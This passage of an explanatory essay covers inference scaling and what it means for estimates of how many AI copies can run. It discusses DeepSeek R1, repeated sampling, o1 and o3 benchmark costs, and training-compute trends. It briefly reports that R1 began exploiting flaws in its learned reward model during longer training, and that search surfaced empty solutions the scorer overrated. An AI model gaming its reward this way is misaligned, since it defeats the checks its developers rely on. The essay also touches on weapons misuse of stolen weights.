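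R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, the version meant for users, the team first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples. They then repeated the reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. Next, they trained the model on selected good outputs, about 800,000 samples according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). A final round of reinforcement learning added rewards for being helpful and harmless. These stages raised the mathematics score only slightly, from 77.9% to 79.8%. The score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests how well a model follows everyday instructions, rose from 24.7% to 87.6%.

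The helpfulness rewards came from another neural network, since no program can check whether an answer is helpful. The team used them only in the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps, because with longer training the model began to exploit flaws in the scoring. For the same reason, they had avoided neural scoring on the reasoning tasks. They also left out mathematical proofs, which they could not reliably check, and did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, where each check took too long to run.

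### Three ways to spend more on a question

A trained model can use more inference compute on a question by writing one longer chain of thought. It can also write many separate answers, with a vote or a checker picking one, or run a guided search in which a second network scores partial solutions.

In a single long chain, the model can build on its earlier work and correct it, but it must generate the tokens one at a time. It can generate separate answers in parallel, but none can draw on the mistakes in the others. Guided search can abandon a bad start early if the scores are accurate enough to identify one. In mid-2024, shortly before o1 appeared, two groups of researchers measured how much separate answers and guided search could improve the performance of ordinary language models.

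### The mathematics of repeated sampling

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a certain problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one correct answer is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the chance p that a single attempt succeeds is 5%, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success and a hundred give 99.4%. If p is 1%, a hundred attempts give 63%. Reaching a 50% chance takes about 0.69/p attempts, so a problem with a p ten times smaller needs about ten times as many.

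*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on five sets of problems, with up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. Its main measure was coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of the SWE-bench software repairs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result by any system at the time was 43%.

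If the model had had a 15.9% chance of solving each problem in one attempt, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them, so its chances must have varied widely from problem to problem. This variation also helps explain the shape of the coverage curves. Let p be the model's chance of solving a given problem in one attempt. With k attempts, the model solves most problems for which p is well above 1/k and few for which p is well below it. If the values of p are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in k adds roughly the same number of solved problems, and coverage rises linearly with the logarithm of k.

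Brown and colleagues found roughly this pattern as the number of attempts grew by up to four orders of magnitude. They fitted the curves with c ≈ exp(akᵇ), where c is coverage, k is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants for each model and task, though the fit was poor in some cases. Weak models often gained the most. Coverage for Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on a set of competitive programming problems. The Pythia models, which had probably seen less code in training, solved none of those problems even with 10,000 attempts.

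Repeated sampling could also be cheaper than using a better model. With the same supporting software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite in five attempts per problem, for $10.80 in total. With one attempt per problem, GPT-4o solved 24% for $39 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

### Why the answer has to be recognizable

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the samples contains a correct answer, but a user still has to find that answer. For a formal proof or a program with good tests, a computer can do this. For most other questions, users depend on a vote or on a network trained to score answers, and both stop improving early as samples are added. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Brown and colleagues found that raising the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 lifted the coverage of one small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 82.9% to 98.4%.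 When a vote or a scoring network had to choose the answer, the largest gain in accuracy from the same increase was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Voting stops improving accuracy as samples are added because it settles on the answer the model gives most often. If the model gives the right answer 20% of the time and a particular wrong answer 30% of the time, more samples make the wrong answer more likely to win.

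An imperfect checker has a similar limit. If each attempt is correct with probability p, and the checker accepts every correct answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones, the expected share of accepted answers that are correct is p / (p + (1 − p)f). For a model that is right once in a thousand attempts and a checker that accepts one wrong answer in a hundred, this share is about 9%, however many answers the model writes. Software tests are better than this but still imperfect. For 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests gave different results on different runs of the same code.

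OpenAI's experiments with o1 illustrate how much a reliable check can improve results. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that announced the model, reports how a version with extra training in programming performed on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Under the contest rules, which allow 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points, about the median for human contestants. That score depended on carefully selecting which 50 solutions to submit, since a random choice would have scored 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362, above the gold medal threshold, without any such selection, because the contest's grader identified the correct solutions.

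The experiments of 2024 fit the distinction Villalobos and Atkinson had drawn between answers that are easy to check and those that are hard to check.

### Matching the method to the question

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied which method works best for which question, using Google's PaLM 2-S* model on MATH. They trained one version of the model to revise its own answers. They also trained a network to estimate, after each step of a solution, how likely the solution was to end in a correct answer, and used these estimates to guide a search. They sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts.

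Revising one answer repeatedly worked best on easy questions, presumably because the first attempt was usually close. A mixture of fresh attempts and revisions worked better on harder questions. Guided search beat plain sampling on questions of medium difficulty. On easy questions, a larger search made the results worse because it found solutions that the scoring network wrongly rated highly, such as ones with repetitive steps and no content. No method made much progress on the hardest questions.

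Choosing the best method for each difficulty level let the team match plain sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example 64 samples instead of 256. This figure somewhat overstates the saving because it leaves out the compute needed to assess each question's difficulty.

They also compared the model with one about 14 times larger that answered each question only once, giving the smaller model enough extra inference compute to equalize the total used for training and inference. The smaller model did better on easy and intermediate questions, provided the developer expected to run it on little text compared with the amount it had trained on. On the hardest questions, more pretraining was the better use of compute. The 2023 exchange rates gave each technique a single range, but in these results the rate depended on the difficulty of the question. A follow-up, *Can 1B LLM Surpass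 405B LLM?* (2025), found that the best method also depends on the model and on the network that scores the steps. With well-chosen methods, a model with one billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on a 500-question version of MATH.

The models in these experiments were bad at using extra compute without special training. Asking them to correct their own mistakes did not work, so Snell and colleagues trained a model specifically to revise its answers. That model still changed about 38% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Reinforcement learning on complete chains of thought corrects this problem directly, because a chain that reaches the right answer but ends with a wrong one earns no reward for correctness.

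### Reading the o1 charts

Two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1 did more than anything else to persuade people that inference compute had become a new way to improve AI. Both show the model's accuracy on the AIME when it gives a single answer, one plotted against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used to answer each question. In both, accuracy rises in a nearly straight line.

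The horizontal axes are logarithmic, however, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. A straight line on such a chart means that

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

where b is the gain from each tenfold increase. If b were 20 percentage points, going from 20% to 40% would take ten times the compute, 60% would take a hundred times and 80% a thousand times. Each equal gain costs a constant multiple of what came before. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, so nobody outside the company could calculate b.

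The post does give figures for repeated sampling with o1. The model solved 74% of the AIME problems with one answer each (GPT-4o averaged 12%), 83% with a vote among 64 answers, and 93% when a trained scoring function chose from 1,000. On average, each tenfold increase in compute therefore added about 5 points with voting and about 6 with the scoring function.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, examined these charts in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). He contrasted them with the chart of Moore's law, whose vertical axis is logarithmic, so that a straight line represents exponential progress. On a log-x chart, as he called it, the horizontal axis is logarithmic, and a straight line means that the compute required rises exponentially. That is typical of brute force, and the coverage curves in *Large Language Monkeys* look similarly straight between about 20% and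 80%. Ord guessed that o1 did better than brute force but argued that OpenAI's charts provided little evidence of it. Better evidence would be a steeper line or a higher plateau than an older system reaches over the same range of compute. If the line only shifts to the left, the compute required falls by a constant factor but still rises exponentially.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to o1. In the brute-force curves, a problem counts as solved if any of the samples is correct, which is useful only to someone with a reliable way to check answers. In OpenAI's charts, only the model's single answer counts. Even if the two lines had the same slope, o1's result would therefore be more useful for questions that no program can check.

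The straight line cannot continue forever, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and it often bends earlier. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots the same models at several levels of reasoning and notes that their scores typically level off as thinking time increases. Nevertheless, on the day of o1's release, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that o1 thought for seconds but that the company wanted later versions "to think for hours, days, even weeks" (quoted in *o1*, 2024).

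### o3 and the ARC-AGI puzzles

The most striking demonstration came on 20 December 2024, when OpenAI presented results for a preview of o3, the successor to o1. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs competitions on the ARC-AGI benchmark, had tested the preview. AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI in 2019 to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Each task consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The tasks require no specialist knowledge, and people can solve many of them almost immediately.

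Larger pretraining runs had barely improved scores on the ARC-AGI benchmark. The scale of base models grew more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a paper on the benchmark's successor. Yet *OpenAI's o3* (Interconnects, 2024) lists scores of 0% for GPT-3, 2% for GPT-4 and 5% for GPT-4o. Reasoning models scored much higher, with 21% for o1-preview and 32% for o1 at its high setting.

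ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives o3's results at two compute settings on a set of 100 tasks that the foundation keeps unpublished:

| Setting | Samples per task | Score | Tokens per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 6 | 75.7% | 335,000 | 1.3 minutes |
| High compute | 1,024 | 87.5% | 57 million | 13.8 minutes |

On 400 published tasks, the scores were 82.8% and 91.5%.

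On the unpublished set, samples averaged about 56,000 tokens at both settings. The high setting used about 170 times as many samples, and therefore tokens, but took only about 11 times as long because samples can run in parallel. The extra compute raised the score by 11.8 points, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase, similar to the gain from voting among o1's answers on the AIME.

OpenAI did not explain how o3 chose among its samples. ARC Prize speculated that the model searched through possible chains of thought, using a network to evaluate them, and believed that the method depended on reasoning examples written and labelled by human experts. R1-Zero, which appeared a month later, learned to reason without such examples.

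The estimated cost of the result changed twice, although the number of tokens stayed the same. OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so ARC Prize multiplied the token counts by the price of another model. In December 2024, Willison (2024) noted in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that the low setting had cost $6,677 for the 400 published tasks. That figure corresponds to $60 per million tokens, the price of o1. ARC Prize withheld the cost of the high setting but disclosed that it used about 172 times as much compute as the low setting.

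In March 2025, OpenAI started selling o1-pro at $600 per million output tokens, ten times the price of o1 (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI platform*). ARC Prize judged o1-pro the better comparison and raised its cost estimates tenfold. In December 2025, it switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, and the estimates fell again.

| Date of estimate | Price applied, per million tokens | Low compute, cost per task | High compute, cost per task |
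|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 (o1) | about $20 | about $3,400 |
| March 2025 | $600 (o1-pro) | about $200 | about $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 (o3-pro) | $26 | $4,560 |

The first two rows show the token counts for the unpublished tasks multiplied by the price ARC Prize used at the time. Published versions of the high-compute figure were rounder. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 costs way way more than you think*, reported a correction from about $3,000 to about $30,000, while *ARC-AGI-2* puts it at $20,000. The last correction also seems to have missed one figure. ARC Prize still lists a cost of $167 for each published task at the low setting, which matches the o1-pro price. At the o3-pro price, it would be about $22.

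These are all estimates of what a customer might have paid, and OpenAI's own costs may have been quite different. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task, so by its latest figures o3 cost about five times as much as a person at the low setting and 900 times as much at the high one.

How much of the jump from o1 to o3 reflects a better model is also uncertain. In his essay on log-x charts, Ord noted that nobody had tested the two at the same cost. Even o3's low setting used more than ten times the compute of o1's. OpenAI had also trained the o3 preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks. The benchmark was also more open to brute force than its designers had intended. In 2020, the best entry in the first competition scored 20%, but the entries together solved 49% of the hidden tasks, mostly by searching through many short programs. The result still matters, because 10,000-fold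 growth in base models had achieved so little on the same tasks, but part of the jump came from compute that OpenAI could also have given to o1.

OpenAI never publicly released the system that set the record. It confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model with less inference compute, a situation Villalobos and Atkinson had predicted in 2023. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks, too few for a fair score.

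### What broke in the 2023 calculations

Inference scaling invalidated the assumption that a model's capability is fixed when its training ends. The o3 preview scored 76% on a set of tasks, and 88% on the same tasks when it could take more samples. OpenAI's customers could soon choose between low, medium and high reasoning for a single model. A forecast of what AI will be able to do in a given year therefore has to specify how much someone is willing to spend on each task. Davidson had partly allowed for this, but the estimates of how many copies of a model could run did not include it.

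After reinforcement learning, tokens no longer corresponded to minutes of human thought at a fixed rate. DeepSeek's training made answers much longer because it rewarded correct ones, although no one had asked for length. On puzzles that many people solve in minutes, o3 used 335,000 tokens per puzzle at its low setting and 57 million at its high setting. At Steinhardt's rate of 500 tokens a minute, those totals equal 11 hours and 1,900 hours of human thought, the second being nearly a full working year.

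The link between better models and being able to run more copies of them also weakened, because a better model no longer required a much larger training run. R1-Zero gained 62 points on the AIME through a short extra stage of training that left the size of its base model unchanged. The developer needed hardly any additional chips, but each answer took more tokens, so the same cluster could work on fewer problems at a time.

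Finally, forecasters had assumed that all tasks need about the same compute for each minute of human work they replace. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, observes that a larger pretrained model needs more compute for every task, whereas a user can choose to use a thousand times more inference compute on a hard mathematics problem than on a simple one. R1 makes some of this adjustment itself by writing less for easy questions, though it still writes more than necessary for some of them. Whether the extra compute helps depends on how often the model would succeed without it and on whether anyone can recognize a correct answer. Two tasks that each take a person an hour can therefore need very different amounts of compute, so the 2023 estimates had no single figure for running compute to divide by.

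## Revised estimates of how many copies can run, from December 2024

The first revision of the 2023 counts appeared just after OpenAI presented o3. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thought earlier estimates such as Karnofsky's implied tens or hundreds of millions of human-equivalents by the time AI could outperform top human experts. In *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* (2024), he argued that the number might be far smaller at first if developers reached that level by using a lot of inference compute on each task.

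### Experts at ten times the price

Greenblatt's illustration used money in place of FLOP. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on compute in 2024, or $570,000 an hour. He expected its compute to grow about 4.5-fold a year, with better hardware contributing a factor of 1.5 and higher spending a factor of 3. Three years of that growth in spending gives about $15 million an hour. He then supposed that a top expert costs $300 an hour and that the first AI to match one costs ten times as much for the same work. An AI can work day and night, about four hours for every hour an employee works, so the calculation is

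($15 million ÷ $300) ÷ 10 × 4 = 20,000 human-equivalents

The spending forecast has held up so far. It implies $45 billion for 2026, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion that year. But the tenfold price was only a supposition, and the estimated number of human-equivalents depends directly on it. If the AI cost the same as the expert, the budget would pay for 200,000 human-equivalents. At a hundredth of the expert's price, it would pay for 20 million, which is within the range of the older estimates.

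Greenblatt doubted that the expensive phase would last. GPT-4o mini was roughly as capable as GPT-4 and about 100 times cheaper. He estimated that they were trained about a year and a half apart, which implies a 20-fold gain in efficiency each year. He admitted he had picked a striking example, but he expected AI systems to speed up the research that makes AI cheaper. If efficiency improved 50-fold in a year, 20,000 human-equivalents would become a million. When a reader asked how long the shortage would continue, he said three months or less seemed plausible.

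For a system that costs ten times as much as an expert to reach the expert's price in three months, costs would have to fall much faster than they have recently. A September 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* found that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, it would take about eleven months.

### One percent of the tasks

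Ord made a more general version of the argument in his February 2025 essay for Forethought and again that October. If a new model needs a hundred times more inference compute for each task, the chips that trained it can handle only 1% as many tasks. Ord notes that you can also think of this as the copies running a hundred times slower. Amodei had expected millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed, but on this view they would work at 0.1 to 1 times human speed.

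The 1% figure compares the reasoning model with an equally capable model that gets its ability from pretraining, but that model would also take more compute to run. Forethought's essay suggests counting each tenfold increase in inference compute as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, which makes a hundredfold increase in inference compute worth about 25 times as much pretraining compute. Under the Chinchilla law, the pretrained model would then need five times as many FLOP per token as the reasoning model. On the same chips, the reasoning model could therefore handle a twentieth as many tasks as the pretrained model.

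The rival's developer might have more chips, though. If it built a cluster 25 times larger for the bigger training run, it would still own that cluster afterwards and could handle 500 times as many tasks as the reasoning model's developer. Ord's factor of 100 lies between these two cases. How many copies are lost depends as much on the size of the training cluster a developer avoids building as on the length of the model's reasoning.

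### Counting workers by their tokens

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy on the tasks its models could already do. It divided the number of tokens OpenAI's models generated each day by the number that would match a person's working day.

Epoch AI estimated the daily token total in two ways. First, it estimated that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for inference, enough for around 10²⁵ FLOP a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens. Second, it worked from usage. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each is 16 trillion tokens. Adding a quarter for business customers who connect to the models directly brings the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion.

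Epoch AI first assumed that people think at 380 words a minute, the same rate Steinhardt used. At that rate, an eight-hour day comes to about 240,000 tokens, so 19 trillion tokens match the work of 80 million people.

It then tried measuring how many tokens the model uses to do the work. The nonprofit METR tests AI agents on software tasks and pays people to do the same tasks, so it knows roughly how long each one takes a person. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour working day takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's daily output matches the work of 2.4 to 24 million people.

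Epoch AI combined the two approaches because the right conversion varies with the task. For example, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens to translate a text than a person would think while translating it. The combined median was 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. These workers can do only what current models can do, so the figure does not mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees. Greenblatt argued that once a system outperforms experts at everything, the number of human-equivalents is at least a lower bound, even if the system is much better at some tasks than at others.

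The token counts also narrow the gap between Steinhardt's method and the brain-based one. Using Epoch AI's highest figure for FLOP per token, one human-equivalent of GPT-5 needs 5 × 10¹² FLOP per second at 500 tokens a minute and 1.7 × 10¹⁴ at a million tokens an hour. The second figure is slightly more than the 10¹⁴ that Karnofsky took from Cotra's work on the brain.

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on the personal blog 01.me, estimated that all the world's chips could support a similar number of AI workers in early 2026, 6.8 million, each generating 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week. That is 2.9 million tokens per worker in an eight-hour day, close to the 2.7 million implied by Epoch AI's median. The two estimates must therefore use very different figures for how many tokens the world's chips can generate.

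### Steinhardt's overhang with a longer hour of work

To get 1.8 million human-years, Steinhardt assumed 30,000 tokens for each hour of human work. Replacing that number with METR's counts for GPT-5, and keeping the rest of his calculation, gives the following results. In his human-years, people think day and night, so the last column gives the number of employees, each working 2,000 hours a year, who would do the same work in 1.2 years, the training time he assumed.

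| Tokens per hour of human work | Human-years from the training budget | Full-time employees matched |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 (Steinhardt) | 1.8 million | 6.6 million |
| 100,000 (GPT-5, low end) | 540,000 | 2 million |
| 1 million (GPT-5, high end) | 54,000 | 200,000 |

Steinhardt's range of 400,000 to 10 million years becomes 12,000 to 3 million years. The top of the new range is still above his original central estimate, so the change is comparable to the uncertainty he had already allowed for.

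Even the figure in the last row of the table is ten times Greenblatt's 20,000, because he assumed that each AI worker would cost much more to run. His price of $3,000 for an hour of expert work would buy 300 million tokens at the $10 per million that OpenAI charged for GPT-5's output. GPT-5 used a small fraction of that on METR's tasks. His scenario therefore describes systems that reach expert level only with extreme amounts of inference, as the o3 preview did on the ARC-AGI puzzles, while METR's counts describe ordinary use on work a model can already do.

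The calculation also applies GPT-5's token use to a hypothetical 2030 model. A better model might solve the same task in fewer tokens, but developers might give it harder tasks that take more.

### Tokens that a model reads again

METR's counts probably include the model's input as well as its output. This matters on long tasks because the program running the agent sends the model the whole history of the task again at each step. If each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the history ends up 100,000 tokens long, but the model has received about 2.5 million tokens of input in total.

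Most of that repetition takes little computation because the server caches the intermediate results for text it has already processed, so it doesn't have to repeat the forward passes. 01.me treats the computation for such input as roughly zero. New input, such as a file the agent opens for the first time, still needs a forward pass for every token.

Some evidence suggests that METR's token counts include repeated input. In November 2025, METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI coding model, through an interface that could not return several outputs for one prompt. METR's agent program therefore used more tokens per action, presumably because it had to resend the prompt for each output. METR raised the budget to 32 million tokens per attempt, although the model gained little beyond 5 million. METR also warned against comparing absolute token use between models.

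For GPT-5, the correction seems modest. *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable*, an analysis of METR's public data, had only a total token count for each attempt. It assumed that half the tokens were input and half output, which roughly matched the exact costs METR had recorded for a few tasks. If that split is right, repeated input makes up at most half of the total. Leaving out all the input would double the recalculated overhang, to between 108,000 and about 1.1 million human-years.

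A more direct estimate uses the same analysis, in which GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks that take people one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. A Princeton University page on the model's test results, *GPT-5 Medium (August 2025)*, lists prices of $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If the numbers of input and output tokens are equal, $1.29 buys about 115,000 of each, or roughly 57,000 to 115,000 output tokens per hour of human work. At that rate, Steinhardt's overhang would be 470,000 to 940,000 years, a quarter to a half of his figure.

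This estimate leaves out failed attempts, which also use tokens. If half of all attempts fail and a failure uses as many tokens as a success, each completed task takes twice as many tokens as a single attempt. For software tasks of about an hour, a twofold to eightfold reduction therefore seems more likely than the 33-fold reduction at the high end of Epoch AI's range. No comparable data exist for most other kinds of work.

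### More chips than one training run needs

Since 2023, reinforcement learning has made more inference hardware available than the original calculation assumed, for two reasons. It needs a large amount of inference, and it adds to the training compute without increasing the compute needed to generate each token. If reinforcement learning uses r times as much compute as pretraining, the overhang (the number of tokens the training compute could generate) grows from 3D to 3D(1 + r), where D is the number of tokens in the pretraining text.

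For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, r was tiny. Ord cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining when it developed Grok 4, which would double the overhang. r would have to be about 2.3 to offset a rise from 30,000 to 100,000 tokens per hour of work, and about 32 to offset a rise to 1 million.

The companies' total stock of chips has grown even more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity the leading developers used for all purposes at the end of 2025, expressed as a number of H100s:

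| Developer | Median estimate | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's capacity had grown 17-fold in two years, from about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023. Epoch AI notes that a developer with a million H100s could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. Newer models take more compute to train than GPT-4 did, but a count of copies based on the chips used in a single training run is now clearly too low, as Steinhardt had thought it might be.

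OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference for its users and research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If the same was true in 2025, OpenAI used more than twice as much compute for inference as for all of that year's final training runs.

Half of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was about 870,000 H100s. At the efficiency Epoch AI assumed in October, those chips could support around 13 million digital workers instead of 7 million. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's models for their own customers, and Epoch AI thinks counting the chips they use might raise OpenAI's total compute by about 25%. It expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute to each grow about fourfold in 2026.

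Some of the new hardware is designed specifically for inference. OpenAI described test results for its own inference chip in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). As companies buy more such chips, the size of the training cluster becomes a worse predictor of how many copies can run.

However, most of the inference chips already serve about a billion people. A developer wanting to run millions of copies for its own purposes would have to take chips from paying customers or from research.

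Long reasoning also makes memory a constraint. The cache that saves a model from reprocessing old text grows with the length of that text, and the chips have to read it from memory for every new token. The 2023 rule of 2 FLOP per parameter doesn't account for this memory use. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives an example of a server with 11 terabytes of memory for caches, enough for 440 copies of a model with an average of 20,000 tokens each. With ten times as much text per copy, the server would have room for only 44.

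An October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* therefore started from the supply of memory. It estimated that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using frontier models, or billions using efficient open models. The upper figures exceed the number of workers in the United States, as Epoch AI's newsletter pointed out. But how much human work each agent does still depends on the tokens it needs per task.

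Developers can also reduce the number of tokens a model uses. Ord describes a process in which a developer uses extra inference to improve a model's answers, then trains a new model to give equally good answers without it. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned by repeating this cycle. With search, the finished program had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185, far above the best human players. Without search, it kept much of the benefit of the earlier searches and still reached 3,055, a professional level. Ord thought it unclear whether the process would work as well for language models. If it did, a developer could first demonstrate an ability with a few copies that use a lot of inference, and later offer it through many copies that use much less.

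### How sudden the impact would be

Under the 2023 assumptions, the developer of the first human-level systems could deploy millions of them at a profit as soon as training ended, then spend the profit on chips to run more. Ord argues that inference scaling weakens this feedback loop, because using ten times as much inference per task can make the systems up to ten times as expensive to run. The first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. In that case, safety researchers could study them and governments could see demonstrations before the systems had much effect on society.

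A small number of copies would still be enough to affect AI research. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier AI companies together employ around 10,000 people, not all of whom are researchers. Greenblatt's 20,000 human-equivalents would be negligible in a world economy with billions of workers, but there would be twice as many of them as there are employees at those companies, and all of them would perform at the level of top experts. A company that used them for AI research could shorten the period in which such systems are scarce.

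AI companies already seem willing to pay high prices for this kind of work. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*, reports that OpenAI's researchers use an average of about $600 in tokens a day. At Greenblatt's rate of $300 an hour, an expert costs $2,400 for an eight-hour day, so the $7,000 the heaviest users spend on tokens would pay for nearly three experts for a day.

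Research also needs compute for experiments, which limits how many copies are worth running. In the forecast behind AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, Dean expects the leading company to use only 6% of its compute to run AI researchers in early 2027. That would be enough for 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second. At METR's rates for GPT-5, each copy would do the work of roughly one to eight people. Dean expects experiments to get more than twice as much compute as the copies, and expects the company not to run more copies because experiments would be the bottleneck.

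A gradual start might not mean a gradual transition. Greenblatt points out that when expert-level systems become cheap, the developer can spend what they used to cost on systems that are substantially better than any expert, so abundant expert-level AI and scarce superhuman AI would arrive at about the same time. Ord adds that if companies use their extra inference mainly to train better models internally, outsiders may not see the progress until a much stronger model is released, which would make the shock more abrupt.

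### What stolen weights would be worth

Someone who steals a model's weights (its trained parameters) avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference. Ord considers a case in which training compute stops growing while inference compute per task rises a hundredfold. The theft then saves only the cost of training a model of the old size. In his February 2025 essay, he noted that this cost was falling about fourfold a year as chips and algorithms improved. Inference would make up most of the expense for anyone who wanted to use the model widely.

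The effect is much smaller for a thief with only a few tasks in mind. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour of human work for $1 to $10. If a thief paid the same, matching 10,000 employees for a year of 2,000 hours each would cost $20 million to $200 million, and a hundred hours of work on one problem would cost $100 to $1,000. If each task took a hundred times more inference, matching the employees would cost $2 billion to $20 billion, which most thieves could not afford. The work on one problem would cost $10,000 to $100,000, which many could still afford.

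Ord therefore makes an exception for small-scale misuse, such as seeking information that would help someone get chemical or biological weapons. Inference scaling may increase this danger, because a thief could raise a weaker model to the necessary level by spending more on a few questions. The same applies to models whose weights anyone can download. Those that need a lot of inference are less attractive for everyday use, but more of them may be capable of a few dangerous tasks.

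His conclusion that weights lose value also depends on companies using the extra inference compute when customers run the model. If they use it in training instead, and the new model learns to reach the same answers with less reasoning, the weights contain the gains from that compute. Anyone who steals them gets a model that is more capable and cheaper to run.

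## Training compute and the source of the gains since 2024

The 2023 estimates of how many copies of a model could run all started from the size of a future training run, which forecasters also expected to largely determine the model's capability. Steinhardt projected a run of 10²⁸ FLOP for 2030. The largest runs of 2026 may be close to his projected path, but many leading models have used much less compute, and their abilities have grown faster than their training compute.

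### Training runs and the projected path

To grow steadily from GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020 to 10²⁸ in 2030, training compute would have to multiply by about 2.8 every year. At that rate, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use just under 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Steinhardt's sources expected growth to slow over time, so his projection for that date would probably have been somewhat higher.

Developers usually keep the size of their training runs secret, but on 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released a partial figure. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many had taken considerably less. The figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*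 on the forum LessWrong.

Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought that Anthropic's strongest lines, Mythos and Fable, were probably exceptions that had used more training compute. He used a working figure of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5 and guessed about 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a larger model whose pretraining Anthropic has put off until January 2027. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading frontier models at roughly 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Nesov worked from prices and chip counts, so his numbers could easily be off by several times. If the 2027 run is as large as he thinks, reaching 10²⁸ by 2030 would take less than a sevenfold increase over three years.

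Steinhardt may therefore turn out to be right about the largest run, but the largest runs no longer reliably produce the best models. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year. Yet most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that and did not clearly beat its rivals.

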